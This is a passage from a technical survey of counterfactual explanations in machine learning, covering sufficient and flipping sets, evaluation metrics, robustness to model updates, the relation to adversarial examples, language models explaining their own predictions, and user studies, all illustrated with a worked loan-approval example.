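A full conversion needs a full list, but a single counterfactual is enough to show that every sufficient reason for the refusal must include missed payments, because {D} is a flipping set. More generally, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. If the lender ignores postcode, for example, then postcode belongs to no minimal set of either kind.

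Listing every set can in principle take a lot of computation, but it is often feasible. Ignatiev and colleagues did it on six datasets for models made of many small decision trees, taking between 0.1 and 17 seconds per case on average. The flipping sets were usually smaller and more numerous than the sufficient sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding the flipping sets and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set, even though finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard.

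Flipping sets can also help interpret attributions. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and SHAP marked some pixels at the edge of the image as important without making clear why. Many of these pixels were flipping sets by themselves. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to detect them. Across 100 images, about 40% of the pixels in the smallest flipping sets were also among SHAP's top pixels, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

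### What the conversion leaves out

When each feature has only two possible values, the set {I, Y} can only mean changing income and years in the job to their average values. A complete list of rules and a complete list of counterfactuals therefore contain the same information, and they differ only in which question they answer directly.

Real features have more than two values, so a flipping set no longer specifies the change. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) makes this explicit by letting the features in such a set take "some arbitrary value". In the full loan model, {I} is a flipping set because an income of 45,000 euros would earn approval, but the set would be the same if the applicant needed 450,000. The program that finds the set usually has an example of a successful change, though not necessarily a close one, but the set omits it. Amgoud and Cooper consider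 such reasons uninformative because of this omission.

Allowing features to take more values also makes the rules less informative. On the full loan model, changing any one feature can reverse the refusal, so the minimal flipping sets are {I}, {Y} and {D}. The only sufficient set therefore contains all three features, and the rule is just that the lender refuses anyone with exactly these figures. Bassan and colleagues describe this strictness as a common criticism of such explanations. The usual remedy is to require only that the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. At a threshold of 75%, two missed payments would count as a sufficient reason in the earlier example, where the other features either stay the same or move to the average. This remedy takes more computation, because finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

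Another remedy is to put ranges into the rule. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens each value in a sufficient set to a range that still guarantees the prediction, and shows that the hitting-set relation still holds. For the loan, one such rule is that the lender refuses anyone with at least two missed payments, at most two years in the job and an income below 45,000 euros. The income limit is exactly what the applicant would have needed. The limit on years is misleading, though, because a third year alone would not have been enough. If the program had widened years first, the ranges would have been under five years and up to 30,000 euros, and the five-year limit would have been the useful one. A rule with ranges can therefore contain a counterfactual, but the applicant can't tell from the rule which of its limits to trust.

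Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their result also depends on the foil. It holds for "why this outcome rather than any other?" but not for a question about one particular alternative. Suppose the lender also offers the smaller loan for scores from −2 up to 0. The sets of features that would get the applicant the full loan are still {D} and {I, Y}, and their hitting sets are still {D, I} and {D, Y}. But keeping missed payments and income fixed no longer guarantees a refusal, because with four years in the job the score is −1 and the applicant gets the smaller loan. {D, I} guarantees only that the applicant does not get the full loan, so the rule answers "Why not the full loan?" but not "Why was I refused?"

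## Measuring the quality of a counterfactual without users

The question "What would it take to get the loan?" has many correct answers, and the lender has to choose which to send. Researchers usually score the candidates with formulas that require only the model and some data. These scores are easy to compute but may not match what people prefer.

### The usual measures

Let x be the original input, x′ the counterfactual, y′ the desired prediction and f the model. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

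Validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the prediction claimed for them. For n applicants,

validity = (1/n) · sum over applicants i of 1[f(x′_i) = y′]

Proximity is the distance d(x, x′), for example the MAD-scaled sum from the 2017 method. Sparsity is the share of features that change. With p features,

sparsity = (1/p) · sum over features k of 1[x′_k ≠ x_k]

Lower sparsity is better here, but papers define the term differently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) counts the features that stay the same, so higher is better. *ACE* (2025) adds up absolute differences, a measure other papers call proximity.

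Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals. Besides the determinant that DiCE uses, a common choice is the average distance between pairs:

diversity = average of d(x′_a, x′_b) over all pairs in the set

Plausibility, in this section, means fit with the data. One version, which *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) calls closeness, averages the distance from the counterfactual to its K nearest real cases:

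neighbour distance = (1/K) · sum over the K nearest real cases t of d(x′, t)

Another version is log p(x′ | y′), where p is a statistical model fitted to the data. This value is high where cases with the wanted prediction y′ are common.

Actionability needs a set A(x) of inputs that the person could reach, usually defined by features that may not change and limits on the others:

actionability = (1/n) · sum over applicants i of 1[x′_i is in A(x_i)]

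Robustness asks whether the counterfactual still works when something changes. For a change of model, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define it as

robustness = Pr[g(x′) = y′]

where g is a model drawn at random from those that might replace f.

The next table applies the measures to four counterfactuals for the loan applicant. In this example, Ana and Ben are the only approved applicants on record, K = 1, and the number of missed payments cannot decrease. Ana earns 50,000 euros and has missed two payments, Ben earns 30,000 euros and has missed one, and both have been in their jobs for two years.

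| Measure | 45,000 euros | 40,000 euros and three years in the job | Five years in the job | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled distance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Features changed | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Distance to the nearest approved applicant | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Actionable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Still valid if the constant falls from −5 to −5.5 | No | No | No | No |

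### Why the scores do not pick a winner

Validity is easy to check, because the lender only has to run its model once on each changed input. But all four counterfactuals are valid, so this check doesn't distinguish between them, and there is no known correct answer to compare them with.

The income of 45,000 euros and the combination of 40,000 euros with a third year in the job are equally close. Sparsity and the distance to the nearest approved applicant both favour the higher income. But the formulas contain no information about the employer, and if the employer will pay at most 40,000 euros, only the combination is useful.

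The tie depends on how one measures distance. If the lender squares the scaled differences, adds them up and takes the square root, the higher income stays at 1.5 but the combination drops to 1.12. The scaling matters as much. Suppose the lender's customers varied more in how long they had held their jobs, so that the MAD for years was 4 instead of 2. Five years in the job would then have a distance of 0.75, closer than any other change, even though the applicant and the lender's formula were the same.

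The measures also conflict with each other. The counterfactual with one missed payment has the shortest distance and matches a real applicant exactly, but it is the only one of the four that the applicant cannot bring about. Diversity conflicts with proximity too. The three single-feature changes have an average pairwise distance of 2.67. Replacing 45,000 euros with 100,000 raises this to 6.33, which improves the diversity score but makes the advice worse.

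Some researchers combine the measures into one number, which requires choosing weights. *ACE* gives validity a weight of 0.125, distance 0.25 and the number of model runs 0.35. These weights suit a paper about reducing model runs, but an applicant has far more reason to care about validity. Dembinsky and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how to combine such scores.

Averages can also mislead. *FlowCF* (2026) computes distance and sparsity only over valid counterfactuals, which is sensible because the distance to an invalid one means little. But a method that succeeds only for applicants who just missed the threshold will then seem to require very small changes. Its distance therefore has to be read alongside its validity and its coverage, the share of people for whom it returns any counterfactual.

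### When the lender updates its model

All four counterfactuals score exactly 0, so any update that lowers their scores makes them fail. If the constant in the lender's formula moves from −5 to −5.5, they all score −0.5. An applicant who had raised their income to 45,000 euros would be refused again. An income of 47,500 euros would still have been approved after this update, though at a distance of 1.75 instead of 1.5.

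Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, found that researchers study four kinds of robustness separately:

- **Model changes:** the counterfactual still works after the lender retrains its model.
- **Model multiplicity:** it works for several models that are about equally accurate, any of which the lender might have used.
- **Noisy execution:** it still works if the person only roughly achieves the change. At 44,900 euros the loan applicant scores −0.02, and the lender refuses.
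- **Input changes:** people with nearly the same figures get similar counterfactuals. Since 45,000 euros and five years in the job tie, a search could send one of them to two almost identical applicants each.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) treat the last kind as a matter of fairness. In their example, two people with comparable finances are refused a loan. One is told that a higher salary would help, while the other is told only that a co-signer and a better credit score would.

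*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) measures robustness to noisy execution with the recourse invalidation rate, the share of inputs around the counterfactual that do not get the desired prediction. If the applicant aims for 45,000 euros and is equally likely to end up slightly above or slightly below, the rate is one half. If they aim for 50,000 and miss by at most 5,000, the rate is zero.

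A strict definition for model changes requires the counterfactual to stay valid for every model whose parameters differ from the current ones by at most δ. The lender's formula has four parameters: 2, 1, −3 and −5. Suppose each can move by up to 0.1. The worst case for the applicant is 1.9, 0.9, −3.1 and −5.1, and with two years in the job and two missed payments, they would then need exactly 50,000 euros:

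1.9 · 5 + 0.9 · 2 − 3.1 · 2 − 5.1 = 0

The applicant therefore needs to earn another 5,000 euros a year to get the guarantee. The extra income raises the score from 0 to 1. Many methods search for robust counterfactuals in the same way, by aiming for a higher score. Jiang and colleagues report that for complex models a high score at one point may not be enough, so some methods also require high scores at nearby points.

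The person can also choose how much protection they want. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, train a group of models and let the user set the minimum share of them that must give the wanted prediction. If the lender had three versions of its formula, with constants of −5, −5.25 and −5.5, the applicant would need 45,000 euros to satisfy one of them, 46,250 to satisfy two and 47,500 to satisfy all three.

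Real updates vary more than this. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six methods designed for robustness and two ordinary ones against eight kinds of model change, on four datasets. These included small random shifts in the parameters, retraining on resampled data, retraining from a new random start and switching to a different network size. They made 25 changed models of each kind for every original model, and kept the counterfactuals fixed while swapping the models.

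The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from a method called APΔS survived small parameter shifts, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. For the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, 96% and 50% survived. A guarantee against small parameter shifts covers the mildest of the eight changes, which altered under 1% of the models' predictions on average. Resampling the training data altered 4.9%.

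The most robust method, RobX, moves a candidate towards a real case that has the wanted prediction and lies in a region where the model's output is stable. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change on every dataset, but with its strictest setting it also produced the most distant counterfactuals on every dataset. Distance alone does not ensure robustness, though. Returning the nearest real case with the wanted prediction required changes about as large as those of the robust methods, but was 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on three of the four datasets.

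Kostrzewa and Zięba also show how a robustness score can hide failures. On wine data, only 72.8% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME were valid for the original model. Of those, 93.1% survived the model changes, so only 67.8% of the requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after the change.

It is debatable whether a counterfactual should remain valid after the model is updated. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) accepts that people may want explanations that reflect the new model after a drastic change, and seeks robustness only against small, routine changes. The answer also depends on whether the counterfactual is meant as an explanation or as advice. "You would have got the loan at 45,000 euros" remains true of the model that refused the applicant, even if the lender later changes the model. It can therefore explain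 the refusal without being robust, although it would need to be quite robust to serve as advice.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard cases are images, such as a photograph of a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. Finding an adversarial example, like finding a counterfactual, means finding the smallest change to x that gives a different output.

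The loan model shows how close the two can be. DeepFool, a well-known attack, moves an input straight towards the decision boundary by

−f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

where w is the list of weights if the model is linear. Here w = (2, 1, −3), ‖w‖² = 14 and f(x) = −3, so the attack adds 0.43 to income and 0.21 to years in the job, and takes 0.64 off missed payments. It arrives at I = 3.43, Y = 2.21 and D = 1.36, the same point as the counterfactual search with a plain squared distance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for linear scores and suitable settings, the 2017 counterfactual method gives the same result as DeepFool and as another popular attack.

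Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), concluded that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent. They attributed the difference between them to meaning, since a person can understand a change in income but not a change in a thousand scattered pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) holds that the terms are not interchangeable because the aims differ. For example, attackers rarely care whether a change is actionable.

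Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that a definition should not depend on how someone intends to use the result. He proposes two formal differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

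His argument for the misclassification condition is convincing. A classifier that labelled every image of a digit correctly would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. One could still ask it for a counterfactual to a picture of a 3, and get a similar picture that really shows a 9.

The closeness condition is harder to accept. Under it, "40,000 euros and three years in the job" is not a counterfactual, because one missed payment is closer. Most practical methods also cannot guarantee that they find the closest change. Freiesleben himself considers this difference the less important one, and accepts that inputs that fail the condition may still be useful explanations.

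Misclassification is also difficult to check outside image recognition. A person can see that a picture shows a turtle, but the true label for a loan application might be whether the applicant would repay, which nobody can observe for an applicant who does not exist. Lying complicates the check further. In Freiesleben's example of an attack, someone gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they own. If our applicant reported one missed payment instead of two, the lender would receive the same figures as Ben's. It might be right to approve an application with those figures, but it would still have misclassified the applicant who lied.

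Many researchers therefore use plausibility to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes adversarial images as changes that exploit a model's weaknesses without altering anything a person would recognise, and lists ways to avoid them, such as penalising inputs that look unlike real data. Plausibility helps with images, but it does not separate the two cleanly, because attackers can use realistic inputs too. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search inside a generative model for realistic cases. The outputs of these two methods resembled each other more than those of methods without this restriction.

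A different check is to run the counterfactual through other models trained on the same task. If they also give the wanted prediction, the counterfactual probably does not depend on a quirk of one model. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret, because different models can have different but equally valid reasons for a prediction. The loan applicant wants to know about the lender that refused them, so another lender's decision is irrelevant.

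Filtering out implausible counterfactuals can even hide the most important fact about a model. Suppose the lender's model also approved any applicant who left the postcode blank. "You would have been approved without a postcode" would be valid and change only one feature, but a filter could remove it because it is unlike any real application. It would be poor advice for an applicant, but an auditor would want to see it first.

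Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Counterfactual Training* that a method can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is very vulnerable to implausible ones. They prefer to fix the model. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals, penalise the model when the finished ones look unlike real cases, and use the unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the model must learn to resist. In their experiments, this made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the models harder to attack. But it also changes how the model decides, so it cannot help explain an earlier model's refusal.

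### What researchers measure

Dembinsky and colleagues give the fullest survey of existing measures, sorting those from 362 papers into 41 groups. They found published uses of fifteen groups with example explanations, the type that includes counterfactuals, and think ten more could be adapted. The table shows the five groups most relevant to counterfactuals, all of which they list only for example explanations.

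| Group | What it covers | Papers proposing a version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality | Distance, or number of features changed | 25 |
| Prediction validity | Whether the input gets the claimed prediction | 18 |
| Input similarity | Fit with the data | 11 |
| Actionability | Whether the changes respect set limits | 7 |
| Diversity | Differences within a set of counterfactuals | 6 |

These figures count papers that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and do not show how often researchers use each measure. Minimality probably comes first because there are many ways to define a distance but only a few to check a prediction.

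The reviewers warn that few measures come with a threshold for a good score, and that many counterfactual methods optimise the same quantities researchers use to judge them. A method that minimises a certain distance should score well on that distance, so a good score is weak evidence that its explanations are good.

The groups also show that the same row of numbers can need different tests, depending on the question it is used to answer. If the lender shows the applicant a typical approved customer, with a high income and no missed payments, a large distance between them is not a flaw. When an example is meant to show what keeps the prediction the same, Dembinsky and colleagues reverse the validity test, so the prediction must not change.

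### A benchmark of 14 methods

The benchmark by Furman and colleagues shows these conflicts in practice, as no method was best on every measure. Its software library, CEL, tests every method with the same data, models and measures. Ten of the methods explain single predictions, two look for one change that works for everybody, and two look for changes that work for groups. Of the 18 datasets, 13 involve classification and five involve predicting a number. The measures are validity, distance, the share of features changed and plausibility, calculated as log density.

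Most of the methods for single predictions reached perfect validity on the classification data, so the differences lie elsewhere:

| Method | Approach | Does well on | Does less well on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX | Adapts adversarial attacks | Shortest distance | Plausibility; validity on mixed data |
| DiCE | Looks for a varied set | Fewest features changed | Plausibility |
| PPCEF and CCHVAE | Use generative models of the data | Validity and plausibility | Number of features changed |
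| SACE | Reuses past cases | Closeness to real data | Distance |
| CEGP | Moves towards typical cases | Few features changed | Speed |

The method derived from adversarial attacks predictably makes the smallest changes, but its counterfactuals are less plausible. A bank that wants short, simple advice might choose DiCE, and one that worries about unrealistic advice might choose PPCEF.

PPCEF's good plausibility score warrants some caution. The benchmark measures density with a normalizing flow, a kind of model that learns how common different inputs are, and PPCEF also uses a normalizing flow to find its counterfactuals. Two of the benchmark's makers also helped develop PPCEF. This overlap doesn't make the score wrong, but it is an example of the circularity that Dembinsky and colleagues describe.

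Counterfactuals tend to be valid less often when the same change is applied to many people. AReS, which searches for fixed changes that work across a whole population, succeeded for only 17% of cases in the adult income data. GLOBE-CE, which keeps the direction of the change the same for everyone but lets its size vary, produced counterfactuals that were almost always valid. T-CREx, the rule-based group method by Bewley and colleagues, gave closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE, another group method, but had a very low success rate.

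The reported scores do not include actionability, diversity or robustness. A high benchmark ranking is therefore not evidence that people could make the changes or that the changes would still work after an update.

### Language models explaining their own predictions

All of these methods are programs that search a model from outside. Researchers can also ask a language model directly what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers are valid and minimal in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

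The researchers used three prediction tasks: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features, and a template turned the values into sentences. They included every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and asked each model to predict the outcome for every one. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, so they could find the closest counterfactual for every case, which is rarely possible with larger inputs.

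Seven models took part, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of them older than today's leading models. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to revise the case so that it would have predicted the opposite. They then gave the revised case to the same model in a new conversation, to see whether the prediction really changed. For valid answers, they also calculated

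excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x* is the closest counterfactual and the largest possible distance in the dataset is 1. On the loan model with the MAD-scaled distance, an answer of 45,000 euros would have an excess distance of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

With no further instructions, the models' answers were nearly always valid but made far larger changes than necessary. All of o3's answers were valid, but their excess distance averaged 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest value of every feature in 46% of cases. This is like telling the loan applicant to earn a million euros, stay in the job for 40 years and never miss a payment, which would work but would not show where the boundary is.

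The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and explained how they would measure it. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were now close to minimal, with an average excess distance of 0.01 or 0.02 for o3, but most of the changes were too small to alter the prediction. Across all models and tasks, the models found a closest counterfactual in 15% of cases, up from 3%.

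Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since o3 always picked the closest of four options in a separate test. Unstable predictions don't explain it either, since 91% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from a DeepSeek model, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own response to the revised case. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

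A counterfactual whose change is too small to alter the prediction is more harmful than one whose change is larger than necessary, because only the first is false. If a model gives a doctor a counterfactual in which a blood pressure of 130 would have led it to predict low risk, and it would not have, the doctor learns something false about the model. Readers can't detect either failure from the text alone, but running the model once with the changed input reveals the false answer.

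The study also bears on what determines which measures to use. The models read each case as sentences, and validity applied to those sentences just as it applies to a row of numbers. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with four definitions of distance, three that compared the feature values and one that used a separate language model to compare the meaning of the sentences. Under all four, every answer was valid when the researchers asked for any counterfactual, but at most about 15% were valid when they asked for a minimal one.

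The models had to return their revised values in a fixed structure, so this is not quite a test of free text. But the benchmark *CEval* had already scored rewritten film reviews by whether the label flipped and how many words changed. Validity and minimality therefore apply to both tables and prose, as long as the explanation answers a how-to-be-that question.

The format of a counterfactual affects how well anyone can measure its validity and minimality. In unrestricted text, checking validity takes one more run of the model. Checking minimality requires knowing the closest text that would have changed the prediction, and there are too many possible texts to try them all.

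## What studies with people have found

Formulas for distance, sparsity and fit with the data can replace human judgement only if they agree with it. Felix Liedeker and colleagues tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, published in March 2026. They trained classifiers on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with CEGP, the method that moves an input towards typical cases, and picked 85 valid ones with a wide range of automatic scores.

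Each of 167 online participants rated about a dozen counterfactual explanations. They saw the original case and the changed one in a table, with the changes highlighted and a short description, and then said whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers mostly rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

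Three of the seven automatic measures were the usual ones for sparsity, proximity and distance to the nearest real cases. Three others measured how confidently two separately trained models gave the new prediction, how much of the SHAP attribution fell on the changed features, and how unrelated those features were to each other, which the paper calls diversity. The seventh, the trust score, divides the distance to the nearest cases of any other class by the distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class. Suppose our loan applicant is the only refused person on record, and Ana and Ben are the only approved ones. An income of 45,000 euros lies 1.5 from the applicant and 0.5 from Ana, so its trust score is 3. An income of 40,000 with three years in the job lies 1.5 from both the applicant and the nearest approved person, so its trust score is 1.

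Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1. Diversity correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity, but they may have the direction wrong. On their rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they did not reverse it, every preference they report should be reversed, including the one for a high trust score. The correlations are weak either way.

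Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of statistical model, and even the best kind, a random forest, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time.

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations (about 0.5 or more), so smaller ones may exist. All the counterfactuals came from one method, and the raters were lay people. Every counterfactual was valid, so the results don't count against checking validity.

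### Costs that differ from person to person

The raters were judging other people's cases, but a refused applicant also has to decide which change to make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine themselves in that position in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers chose between two counterfactuals for each of 20 refused loan applications. One was always closer to the application by plain distance, and the other was closer by a distance weighted by how hard the researchers judged each feature was to change.

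Participants chose the option with the shorter plain distance about 64% of the time. Each pair set proximity against another measure, so this result favors proximity, although Choudhury and colleagues present it as a poor one. The pilot is better evidence against the researchers' own weights. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrowed less. Another thought a credit score was easier to change than an income, while a third ranked the credit score as the hardest feature to change.

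The second study therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people, in two interviews of about an hour. The measure was

weighted proximity = sum over features i of w_i · |x_i − x′_i| / range_i

where w_i is how hard this person finds it to change feature i. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. The researchers estimated the weights from these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns a series of pairwise choices into a strength for each option. In the second interview, participants chose the counterfactual that was closer by their own weights over one that was closer by plain distance 80.2% of the time.

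The interviewers also looked for limits by increasing the change in a participant's chosen option step by step until the person switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant would not consider any credit score above 780, because it would take years of punctual payments. Another ruled out raises of more than 20%, since those would require a new job. Participants chose round figures about half the time, so rounding made no difference.

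From these results the researchers built a two-stage model of how people choose, called acceptability and weighted proximity (AWP):

1. Discard every counterfactual that changes some feature by more than the person's limit.
2. Of the rest, choose the one with the lowest weighted proximity.

Suppose our applicant would accept up to 10,000 euros of extra income and up to three more years in the job, and finds income twice as hard to change as time in the job. The first stage removes the income of 45,000 euros and the missed payment, which nobody can undo. The two remaining options tie at 1.5 on the MAD-scaled distance. With a weight of 2 for income and 1 for time in the job, the weighted distance is 2 · 1 + 1 · 0.5 = 2.5 for 40,000 euros and three years in the job, and 1.5 for five years in the job, so the model predicts that the applicant will choose to wait.

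AWP correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices. In the rest of the 369 scenarios, at most one option was acceptable, so the second stage was not needed. The researchers also built the model from the same interviews, and they accept that this may make its results look better than they should. The evidence for personal weights is stronger, because the weights came from one interview and the test from another. A lender could ask applicants for their limits and enter them in a method such as DiCE.

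### What people can do with a counterfactual

People can prefer an explanation without learning anything from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured preference and learning. They told 127 participants about an app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. In 40 training cases, participants guessed the app's verdict, then saw the right answer and a sentence about it. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

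| Average | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Participants given counterfactual explanations made significantly more correct predictions than those given descriptions, but not significantly more than those given causal explanations. The type of feature mattered more. Participants did better when asked to judge by a categorical feature (gender or whether the stomach was full) than by weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. They also improved between the two phases only on the categorical features. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. One possible reason is that the categorical features had fewer values to learn, since gender had two and drinking time had 60.

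The same team followed this up with a 2023 paper. According to Choudhury and colleagues, it reported two experiments with over 330 participants, who made more accurate predictions with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. Participants also understood counterfactuals with categorical changes more easily than mixed ones. Warren, Byrne and Keane published an extended version in 2024, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems (Extended Paper)*.

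An earlier study, *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), had found less benefit. Participants without diabetes imagined having it and chose insulin doses with the help of an advice system. One group received rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal one above 30. Another group received two past cases, one for each piece of advice, and a third received no explanation.

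In the first experiment, with 45 people, those given rules as explanations were significantly better at naming the factor that had decided the advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the system was right only two thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow its advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

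Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer found a much larger benefit with a game they introduced in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022). Players feed a pack of aliens with leaves from five plants, without knowing which combinations make the pack grow. The game has 12 rounds, and after every two rounds players see a summary of their choices. Half of them also see a counterfactual, a choice that would have worked better.

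In the first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, growth depended on three plants. No player without counterfactuals had more than the minimum of two aliens in the last round, while the packs of players with counterfactuals grew. The second experiment had 43 players and a rule involving two plants. Some players succeeded without counterfactuals, but those who had them were clearly ahead from the fifth round.

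These players had more information than the control group, including a better answer that they could copy. The second experiment suggests that some of them did copy it, because players with counterfactuals fed the aliens better but were no better at saying which plants mattered. Counterfactuals have shown no benefit in other tasks. In the journal version of the paper, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which people performed about equally well with counterfactuals and with mere descriptions.

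Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used the same game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group got the closest counterfactual, and the other got the closest one that occurred in the training data, which made it plausible in the sense of fitting the data. The researchers expected the plausible ones to help more. Among the 74 players they analysed, those given the closest counterfactuals did better, although the gap was significant only in the last two rounds. The two groups' ratings did not differ. Choosing counterfactuals by a score like proximity can therefore affect what people learn without affecting how they rate the explanations, which is one reason to keep such a score even if it correlates weakly with ratings. Plausibility might help more in a familiar setting such as loans, because players who know nothing about aliens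 can't tell which meals are realistic.

*For Better or Worse* (2023), an experiment with 161 people, compared four groups. One saw how an outcome could have been better, one saw how it could have been worse, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw nothing. The first group performed best.

The most recent comparison is less favourable to ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. Each group saw the model's prediction with feature importance scores, a counterfactual with single values, a counterfactual with ranges of values, or no explanation. Only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. Although the paper calls ranges superior, it found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation.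 When participants later had to predict the model's output for new houses, no group did better than any other. People with ranges may therefore have done better in the first task because they stayed closer to the model's price, which was on the screen, and not because they understood the model better. The group with ranges also chose to let the model decide more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the features of the house.

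### What people think of a counterfactual

Counterfactuals have a clearer advantage in people's ratings than in their task performance, at least over some alternatives. In the drink-driving study, participants rated counterfactuals significantly higher than causal explanations for both satisfaction and trust, although the groups given each type predicted about equally well. Counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than plain descriptions on either rating, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of causal explanations such as "because he drank four units".

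Ratings are also poor evidence of understanding. In the diabetes study, people who were shown rules felt they understood the system better than people who got no explanation, but across all participants this feeling was uncorrelated with how well they predicted the system's advice (r = −0.007).

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, collected only preferences. They presented 17 personal contacts with six scenes in which a smart home or office did something puzzling, such as leaving a speaker on. In each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation was a clear favourite. Participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher, at 4.24 against 2.94. They rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53, but this difference means little with so few people.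 They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and could.

### Question, format and content changed together

Most of these comparisons changed more than one thing, so it is hard to attribute the differences to counterfactuals themselves. Kuhl and colleagues cite a study by Le and colleagues in which people found counterfactual explanations more intuitive and useful than pictures of feature importance. The counterfactuals answered a different question and also used a different format. People may have liked learning what would change the outcome, or just found the pictures hard to read.

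| Study | Question | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Why, or how to be that | One sentence in both | The counterfactual adds a second value |
| Trapp and colleagues | Why, or how to be that | One sentence in both | Sometimes the same fact, sometimes a different one |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Why this advice and not that, in both | Rule, or two examples | Only the rule states the thresholds |
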